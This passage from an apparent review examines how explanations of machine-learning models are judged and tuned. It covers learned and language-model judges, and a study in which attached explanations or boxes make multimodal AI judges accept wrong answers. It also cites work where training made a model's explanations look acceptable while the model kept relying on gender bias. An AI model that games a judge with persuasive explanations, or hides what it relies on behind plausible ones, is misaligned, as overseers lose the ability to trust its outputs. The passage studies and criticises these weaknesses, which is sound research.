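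More recent human data can show whether such scores still work on newer networks. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people about features of six vision transformers. Participants predicted where a feature would respond in a new image or described what it represented. Four widely used general-purpose models were consistently harder to interpret than ordinary classifiers of the same size. An automated score that matched human judgments on older networks should reproduce that difference.

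### Predicting which explanations people will reject

A developer may only need a judge that catches bad explanations before users see them. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* trains a program called REX to do this. If REX rates an explanation as poor, the system withholds both the prediction and the explanation and leaves the decision to a person.

The test used a model that estimates how likely a football shot is to become a goal. For 1,050 shots, participants saw the players' positions, the estimate and SHAP values for features such as the distance to the goal. Five participants rated each explanation from 1 to 5, and an average below 3 counted as poor. REX learned to predict which explanations were rated poor, using the SHAP values and computed scores for faithfulness and stability.

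The researchers measured the chance that REX would give a randomly chosen good explanation a higher score than a randomly chosen poor one:

| Judge | Chance of ranking the pair correctly |
|---|---|
| REX | 0.64 |
| PASTA-score, adapted to tables | 0.53 |
| Similarity to explanations seen in training | 0.49 |
| The model's confidence in its prediction | 0.46 |
| Similarity of the shot to shots seen in training | 0.39 |

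REX was the best of the five but got more than a third of such pairs wrong. The researchers had removed explanations on which raters disagreed strongly, which probably made the task easier. The adapted PASTA-score had no vision-language encoder, so its low result is weak evidence about the original.

REX also scored between 0.67 and 0.99, averaging 0.85, on five datasets with simulated human judgments. The simulated judgments followed fixed rules about which features should matter, and an explanation also had to be reasonably faithful and stable to count as good. Real people don't apply fixed rules like these, so a judge that does well on simulated ratings may do much worse on real ones.

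### Asking a language model for ratings

Researchers can give a general-purpose language model an explanation and a list of questions instead of training a judge. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, such as clarity and faithfulness. They prompted it to answer as a machine learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. All the explanations were for models that use tabular data, so the results don't cover images or free text.

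The reported rank correlation between GPT-5.4's ratings and human ratings is 0.693. Forty-eight people took part, but they all rated explanations of the same case, in which a model predicted whether a phone customer would cancel. The correlation uses only the four text-only explanations. Averaging the ratings of each explanation on each of the eight qualities gave 32 human averages to compare with 32 from GPT-5.4. Even if we treat these pairs as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.45 to 0.84.

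A bigger problem is that the correlation combines differences between explanations with differences between qualities. Suppose people and the model rate two explanations like this:

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation A, clarity | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Explanation B, clarity | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Explanation A, helps me act | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Explanation B, helps me act | 2.9 | 3.1 |

The model rates the wrong explanation higher on both qualities, yet the rank correlation across all four rows is 0.6 because both people and the model rate the explanations higher for clarity than for usefulness. In the full set of ratings, GPT-5.4 also gave much higher marks for clarity (5.70 on average) than for helping someone act (2.89), so this effect could account for much of the 0.693.

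The correlations for single qualities ranged from −0.894 for helping someone act to 1.0 for simplicity and transparency. Each is based on four explanations, and a random ranking of four items has a 1 in 24 chance of matching another exactly. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues rightly call these figures exploratory and say that researchers should use the model's ratings to help decide what to test on people, not to replace those tests.

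GPT-5.4's ratings of faithfulness deserve particular caution. The prompt named the explanation method and the type of model, but GPT-5.4 could not run the model to see what it used. SHAP got the highest ratings for faithfulness, and explanations of logistic regression, a simple and well-understood model, got higher ratings than those of more complex models. GPT-5.4 may have repeated what people commonly write about SHAP and logistic regression. For SHAP and LIME, its faithfulness ratings correlated weakly and negatively with a deletion metric (−0.127). Their correlation with the stability of the explanation was as high as 0.749, but the researchers note that this may only reflect SHAP being both more stable and more highly rated than LIME.

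*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 language models with 216 people who rated explanations of film recommendations. The models' rankings of the explanations agreed moderately with people's, but their ratings often differed, and agreement depended on the size of the model and which quality of the explanation was being rated. Neither the models nor the people reliably noticed false statements, so a model can agree with people because both miss the same errors.

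### Explanations make judges accept wrong answers

Developers also use model judges to decide whether another model's answer is right. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested whether adding an explanation to the answer changes the verdict. Their benchmark, JUPE, has 250 questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. The results below are for its main set of 180 questions, which has 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones. Fourteen models used the image to judge each answer twice, once on its own and once with an explanation that supported it.

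| Attached to the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |

The judges were already poor at catching wrong answers, and explanations made them worse. But they also rejected fewer correct answers, so we need to know whether they became less able to tell right from wrong or just more willing to accept any answer. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. Let *W* be the share of wrong answers rejected and *R* the share of correct answers rejected:

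- Discriminability, *d′* = *z*(*W*) − *z*(*R*), is higher when the judge separates right from wrong better.
- The criterion, *c* = ½[*z*(*W*) + *z*(*R*)], is lower when the judge accepts answers more readily.

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and smaller shares become negative. Without explanations, the averages in the table give *d′* = −0.19 − (−0.73) = 0.54 and *c* = −0.46. With plain explanations, *d′* is 0.61 and *c* is −0.84. When both measures are calculated for each judge separately, the average criterion falls by 0.39, while the average change in discriminability is too small to distinguish from zero.

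The judges were therefore about as good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones as before, but their threshold for accepting an answer was lower. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so it barely reflects this change. But a developer using the judge to measure another model's accuracy would still be misled. If half of that model's answers are correct, a judge with these average rates would accept 67% of all its answers without explanations and 79% with plain explanations.

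Two controls show that the content of the explanation matters. Empty text that only looked like an explanation made judges slightly stricter, and explanations taken from other questions made them much stricter. Judges apparently detect when an explanation doesn't fit the answer, but they too often count one that fits as evidence that the answer is right.

Not every judge became more accepting. With plain explanations, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers than before. But GPT-5.6 Luna did become more accepting on a separate dataset of questions about objects in photos, so a judge's results on one dataset may not hold on another.

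On that separate dataset, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without explanations and 57.5% with them. Drawing a red box around the object named in the answer lowered the rejection rate to 50.3%, even though the box gave no evidence that the object was the right one. A heatmap might have the same effect, since it also makes part of the image look like evidence.

Cai and colleagues tested several changes to the judges' prompt on explanations written to be more persuasive. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average. But telling them to be conservative raised one judge's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 percentage points and slightly lowered another's.

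### Asking whether the advice would work

The question a judge answers can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) studied explanations that language models wrote for refused requests, including applications for housing and food assistance.

In one case, a family applying for public housing in the US has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a refusal. The explanation mentions only the assets. This reason is true, but if the family reduces its assets and applies again, it will be refused because of the home.

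Because the decisions follow written rules, a program can work out whether an explanation gives the person a way to get the decision reversed. It checks whether changing only the facts named in the explanation could reverse the decision. No change to the family's assets alone would reverse it, so the explanation fails. An explanation that named both the assets and the home would pass.

Three model judges each rated 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5 on whether the reasons were true and whether changing the named facts would get the request approved. All the explanations were for refusals with more than one reason. The last two columns give the chance that a judge rated an explanation that passed the program's check above one that failed:

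| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | Rating for true reasons | Rating for whether the advice would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

When asked whether an explanation named a true reason, the judges passed nearly everything. Most explanations did name one, so the high pass rate isn't necessarily a mistake. But the ratings were barely related to whether the reasons were true, at 0.54 to 0.56, so the judges were poor at this question too.

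When asked whether the advice would work, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma-4-31B did well, perhaps because they had to consider what would happen next instead of just finding the stated reason in the rules. Qwen3.8-27B was much less accurate on the same question. Without the program's answers, a developer would not have known which judge to use.

The program's check is lenient because it passes an explanation if some change to the named facts would work, even if the explanation doesn't suggest that change. In one test, Arunkumar V applied the exact changes that explanations proposed, and only 59% to 64% of the explanations that had passed the check led to approval. A judge that scores 0.97 agrees closely with the check, but may therefore still approve advice that fails in practice.

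### What validation does a model judge need?

Researchers usually validate a model judge by showing that its ratings correlate with people's. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable*, argue that this is weak evidence when the human ratings are unreliable, or when people and the model answer different questions. They found that instructions and scales differed between studies that used the same human ratings of summaries. The original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 with a written definition. One later study gave its model judge a different definition and a scale from 1 to 3, and another gave no definition.

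The judge should therefore get the same question and scale as the people it is meant to replace. Researchers can compare it with a person by leaving out one annotator at a time and measuring how well that annotator and the judge each agree with the rest. This removes the advantage that the PASTA annotators had because their own votes helped set the benchmark they were scored against.

The comparison should also match the decision the judge will make. If a developer wants to choose the clearer of two explanations, the judge has to rank explanations correctly on clarity, which a correlation pooled across eight qualities doesn't test. Once there are enough raters for stable average ratings, adding explanations helps more than adding raters. Measuring a correlation of about 0.5 to within 0.1 takes roughly 220 explanations of separate cases. The XAI-Arena figure is based on four explanations of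 one case.

Researchers could test whether a model judge responds to the explanation itself by hiding the name of the explanation method, or by keeping the name and swapping in another method's output. If the ratings follow the name, the judge is rating the method's reputation. For heatmaps, the judge should also match human ratings better than a rule that scores each map by its format or by how much of its highlighting lies near the centre.

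Human ratings are the wrong standard for a model that judges correctness, because people miss errors too. Such a model needs test cases with answers known to be right or wrong, presented with and without explanations. Cai and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for right and wrong answers, along with discriminability and the criterion.

Ratings of faithfulness need a ground truth built into the test, as in the questions about coloured shapes. Besides the photo, the label and the heatmap, the judge would also need information such as the classifier's output when someone covers the dog or the lawn.

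Validation on one group or task doesn't automatically apply to another. The PASTA-score was trained on ratings from 24 young adults in India who viewed everyday photos and pictures of monuments. Its training included nothing that would help predict the complaints of a legal expert reading fragments of a court case. Developers who use a judge in a new setting need new ratings from the people who will read the explanations there, and they need to repeat the check when they change the judge or adopt a new explanation method.

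## What happens when explanations are tuned to match people?

A developer who can predict people's ratings can use the predictions to produce explanations that people will rate highly. One way is to change only the explanation. If the dog classifier relies on the lawn, the developer can shift its heatmap onto the dog, but the classifier will still rely on the lawn. The other way is to retrain the classifier to rely on the dog, in which case a faithful heatmap will move there too. The heatmaps may look the same in both cases.

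### Steering a heatmap with predicted ratings

Kazmierczak and colleagues tried the first approach on RISE, which averages many random masks. Each mask's weight is normally the class score, the classifier's output for the masked photo. They added the human rating that the PASTA-score predicts:

weight = *λ* × predicted rating + (1 − *λ*) × class score

Suppose one mask leaves mostly lawn visible and another leaves mostly the dog. A classifier that relies on the lawn gives "dog" a score of 0.9 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The judge's ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are 0.2 and 0.8.

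| *λ* | Weight of the lawn mask | Weight of the dog mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

At *λ* = 0, the result is ordinary RISE. With some weight on the ratings, the sample maps had fewer vague areas and located objects slightly better. At *λ* = 1, they marked unimportant regions as important and left out important ones. We should expect this, because the weights then depend only on the photo, the mask and the label. Two classifiers that both output "dog", one because of the dog and one because of the lawn, would get the same map.

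The improvement at small *λ* is harder to interpret. RISE maps are noisy because they come from a limited number of random masks, and the ratings may have removed some of that noise, but they would also weaken the highlighting on a patch of lawn that the classifier actually used. Kazmierczak and colleagues based these observations on sample maps, which can't show how often each effect occurs.

A small *λ* may also have more influence than it seems. If the predicted ratings keep their scale of 1 to 5, they can differ between masks by up to 4 points, while class scores can differ by at most 1. The two parts would then have the same potential influence at *λ* = 0.2.

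### Choosing the best-rated method for each photo

A developer can also choose which map to show without changing any of them. Kazmierczak and colleagues explained a ResNet-50 with several methods and kept the map with the highest predicted rating for each photo, which came from FullGrad nearly half the time. The selected maps had an average faithfulness correlation of 0.063, compared with 0.058 across all the methods. The researchers conclude that selection can make explanations easier to interpret without making them less faithful.

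A difference of 0.005 is very weak evidence of improvement. On another faithfulness score, the standard deviation for this network's maps was about 0.2. If the correlations vary as much, the gain is about a fortieth of a standard deviation. Distinguishing it from zero would take roughly 7,000 independent photos, and the whole PASTA dataset has 1,000. The choice of metric also matters. Hedström and colleagues found faithfulness correlation unreliable for ranking methods, and FullGrad tied for last on this network when the ROAD fill-in was used.

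Choosing a method at random would also give an average of 0.058, so the result is about what we would expect if predicted ratings were unrelated to faithfulness. That suggests selection does little harm on average, but the average can hide harm on the most important photos. If one method marks the lawn and another marks the dog, the selector will probably choose the one that marks the dog, even when the classifier used the lawn.

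### Training image networks on human maps

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* took the second approach in 2022. The researchers first compared 84 networks with human maps from the ClickMe game. They correlated each network's gradient map with the human map and divided the result by 0.66, the agreement between maps from two halves of the players.

The best-aligned network, DenseNet121, reached 38% alignment. Among more accurate networks, alignment fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate, ConvNeXt, classified 85.8% of photos correctly but had only 22% alignment, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Only half of the networks scored higher than an average of the human maps, which mostly reflects people's preference for the middle of a photo.

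The researchers then trained four networks with an added penalty for gradient maps that differ from the human ones, which they call harmonisation:

*L* = *λ*₁ Σᵢ ‖*z*(*Pᵢ*(*g*))⁺ − *z*(*Pᵢ*(*φ*))⁺‖ + *L*(classification) + *λ*₂ Σ *θ*²

Here *g* is the network's gradient map and *φ* is the human map. The first term compares them in four steps:

1. *Pᵢ* blurs and shrinks both maps to scale *i*, so that they have to match in outline as well as in detail.
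2. *z* rescales each map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so multiplying a whole map by two makes no difference.
3. The plus sign sets negative values to zero, which leaves only the areas of above-average importance.
4. The formula measures the difference between the two maps and adds up the results over all scales.

The second term is the ordinary loss for wrong labels, and the third keeps the network's weights *θ* small. Photos without a human map contribute nothing to the first term.

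Harmonisation raised a vision transformer's alignment from 28.7% to 72.6% and improved its accuracy by 4%. A third network, EfficientNetB0, became much better aligned but hardly more accurate. Part of the transformer's gain in accuracy may come from the training settings. The researchers describe checking that ordinary training with these settings matched published results, but only for the other two networks.

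The rise in alignment mainly shows that the training worked, because the score uses the same kind of gradient map and human map as the penalty. A separate experiment is better evidence that the network itself changed, because it compared the networks' answers instead of their heatmaps. The networks and 199 people, who had about half a second per photo, decided whether partly hidden photos showed an animal. As more of the important features became visible, the harmonised transformer's accuracy rose in a more human-like way than the ordinary transformer's, although the penalty did not require this.

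### Alignment in newer vision models

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) reports that the gap has grown. The best-aligned network, a ResNet-50 trained on photos altered to fool it, captured about half of the variance in the human maps. Alignment dropped steeply among more accurate networks, which had begun to use features such as background textures and labels in the image. But training on altered photos can make gradient maps cleaner, so some of the ResNet-50's score may reflect how its maps look.

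Researchers still use the 2022 procedure, sometimes with changes. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) applies it to a classifier built on a separately trained image encoder, and adapts the heatmap so that the encoder doesn't dominate it. A difference in alignment between such a model and an older one could therefore come partly from how the heatmap was made.

Whether networks should be aligned with people also depends on the task. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* cites evidence that training on human importance maps improves object recognition. Training networks to judge image similarity as people do has helped with image search but sometimes made classification worse.

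### Training text classifiers on human rationales

For text, researchers add a similar penalty when an explanation method's word scores don't match the words people marked. They expect a classifier that relies on "superb" and "moving" to work better on new kinds of reviews than one that relies on accidental patterns in its training data.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether classifiers trained this way really rely more on the marked words. They trained a language model on short excerpts from film reviews and used one explanation method in the penalty. They then examined the model with explanation methods not used in training.

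The first four rows below give the chance, in percent, that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so random scores would get 50. The last three give F1 for the predicted labels. "Strictly" means the researchers forced the penalty close to its lowest possible value. Attention rollout combines attention weights from all layers, and DecompX also traces each word's contribution through the whole network.

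| | Ordinary training | Trained to match top-layer attention | Trained strictly to match attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match by top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Match by attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Match by Input × Gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| Match by DecompX | 58.5 | 58.4 | 76.9 |
| F1, test excerpts | 94.4 | 94.3 | 91.1 |
| F1, full film reviews | 91.0 | 93.1 | 89.6 |
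| F1, Yelp reviews | 94.4 | 95.1 | 92.4 |

In the middle column, the score used in training more than doubled and the other three hardly moved. A fifth method rose a little, from 59.0 to 64.5. The other scores can stay nearly flat because each layer of the network mixes information between words. By the top layer, the position of "superb" may also carry information about "plot" or "but", so the model can put all its top-layer attention on "superb" and still use the other words through the layers below.

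This model also did slightly better on reviews from other sources. Much of the average gain came from fewer training runs going badly. The other explanation methods give little support for the idea that the model improved because it had learned to use the right words, though the first row alone might suggest it.

In the right-hand column, every method shows more reliance on the marked words, so the model itself probably changed. But the model became less accurate on all three kinds of review. Strictly matching Input × Gradient instead lowered F1 on full film reviews to 75.8.

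These losses may be smaller with better rationales. The marked words for the training excerpts came from a rule of thumb, and Carton and colleagues had already found that human rationales for film-review snippets were poor evidence for classifiers. Ferreira and colleagues also tested only one language model and one task.

### When do human rationales help?

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, trained classifiers on the full texts and also on the words people had marked, with random words from the same text as a contrast. The training loss doesn't use any explanation method, so a classifier can't lower it just by changing what one method shows.

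The researchers tried three classifiers on three datasets, and LIME's explanations became more plausible in all nine cases. The gains were mostly small, between 0.4 and 2.5 points out of 100 on the area under the precision-recall curve. Accuracy changed by less than one point in eight cases. In the ninth, a simple word-count model of hate speech, plausibility rose by 7.0 points and accuracy fell by 9.4. They picked each model by hand after seeing its test results, so these trade-offs are probably better than a developer could expect on new data.

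Faithfulness scores were mixed. Sufficiency improved by up to 0.40, while comprehensiveness usually got slightly worse. The gain in sufficiency is weaker evidence than it seems, because these classifiers had been trained on isolated words. They may handle a short extract better without relying on it more when given the whole text.

Other studies suggest that the amount of data matters. *REFER* (2023) reports that a small number of human highlights can improve performance, especially when training data are scarce. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) trained models to write reasons like the ones people had written. This sometimes made the models rely less on misleading patterns, and larger models benefited more. When training data were plentiful, however, it could make models rely on those patterns more. Human explanations may help more when data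 are scarce because a model with few examples has more to learn from being shown which words matter.

Choosing the most informative rationales may not help either. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* found that these rationales were unlikely to help a model classify the text correctly. It also found no relationship between how sufficient the rationales were and how well a model could learn to identify the marked words.

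### A chest X-ray example from 2026

In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained networks to recognise seven chest conditions and penalised Grad-CAM maps that fell outside boxes drawn by radiologists. They trained 224 networks to compare eight versions of the loss at four strengths. In the one example they show, fluid around the lungs, the penalty lowered peak accuracy by about 1% and produced a map concentrated in the boxes. Stronger penalties left median accuracy about the same but made results more variable.

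One of their measures of explanation quality, "top saliency precision", is the share of the map's strongest pixels that lie inside the boxes. The training loss is 1 minus that share, so training optimizes this measure directly. A high score on new X-rays shows that the maps' strongest pixels still tend to fall inside the boxes, but not that the network relies on those areas to make its diagnosis.

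The measure also can't produce a high score when the finding is small. The "strongest" pixels are the half of the map with the highest values, so if a box covers a tenth of the X-ray, at most a fifth of those pixels can lie inside it.

Oddly, this measure got worse as the penalty grew stronger, while the share of the map's total value inside the boxes rose. This may be partly because the loss, as written, counts pixels above a cut-off. Tiny changes to the network usually don't change that count, so it can't guide training unless the software uses a smoother version.

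Faruqui and Dubey describe the results as an improvement in faithfulness, but all three of their explanation measures compare Grad-CAM with the boxes. To test faithfulness, they could cover the boxed area and check whether the diagnosis changes, or examine the same networks with a method not used in training.

### Why a plausibility score loses its value as evidence

A high plausibility score is evidence that a model uses human cues only if models that use them get high scores more often than models that use shortcuts. Suppose half of all models use human cues and, without tuning, 80% of these get a high score, compared with 20% of the others. A model with a high score then has an 80% chance of using human cues.

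Now suppose developers train every model for a high score, and 95% get one, whether or not they use the human cue. The chance that a high-scoring model uses that cue is back to 50%, the same as before scoring. The training may also have made more models use the cue, as harmonisation seems to have done. If so, we have more reason to trust them, but we would need another test to find out, because the scores would be high either way.

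*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which training made a model's explanations look acceptable to people while the model kept relying on gender bias.

Testing on new data doesn't solve the problem, since a model can learn to produce plausible explanations for new inputs too. A second explanation method is a better check, as the text classifier results showed, but only if it isn't used in the tuning. If a developer trains 50 models and keeps the one that scores best on the second method, the developer has tuned to that method as well.
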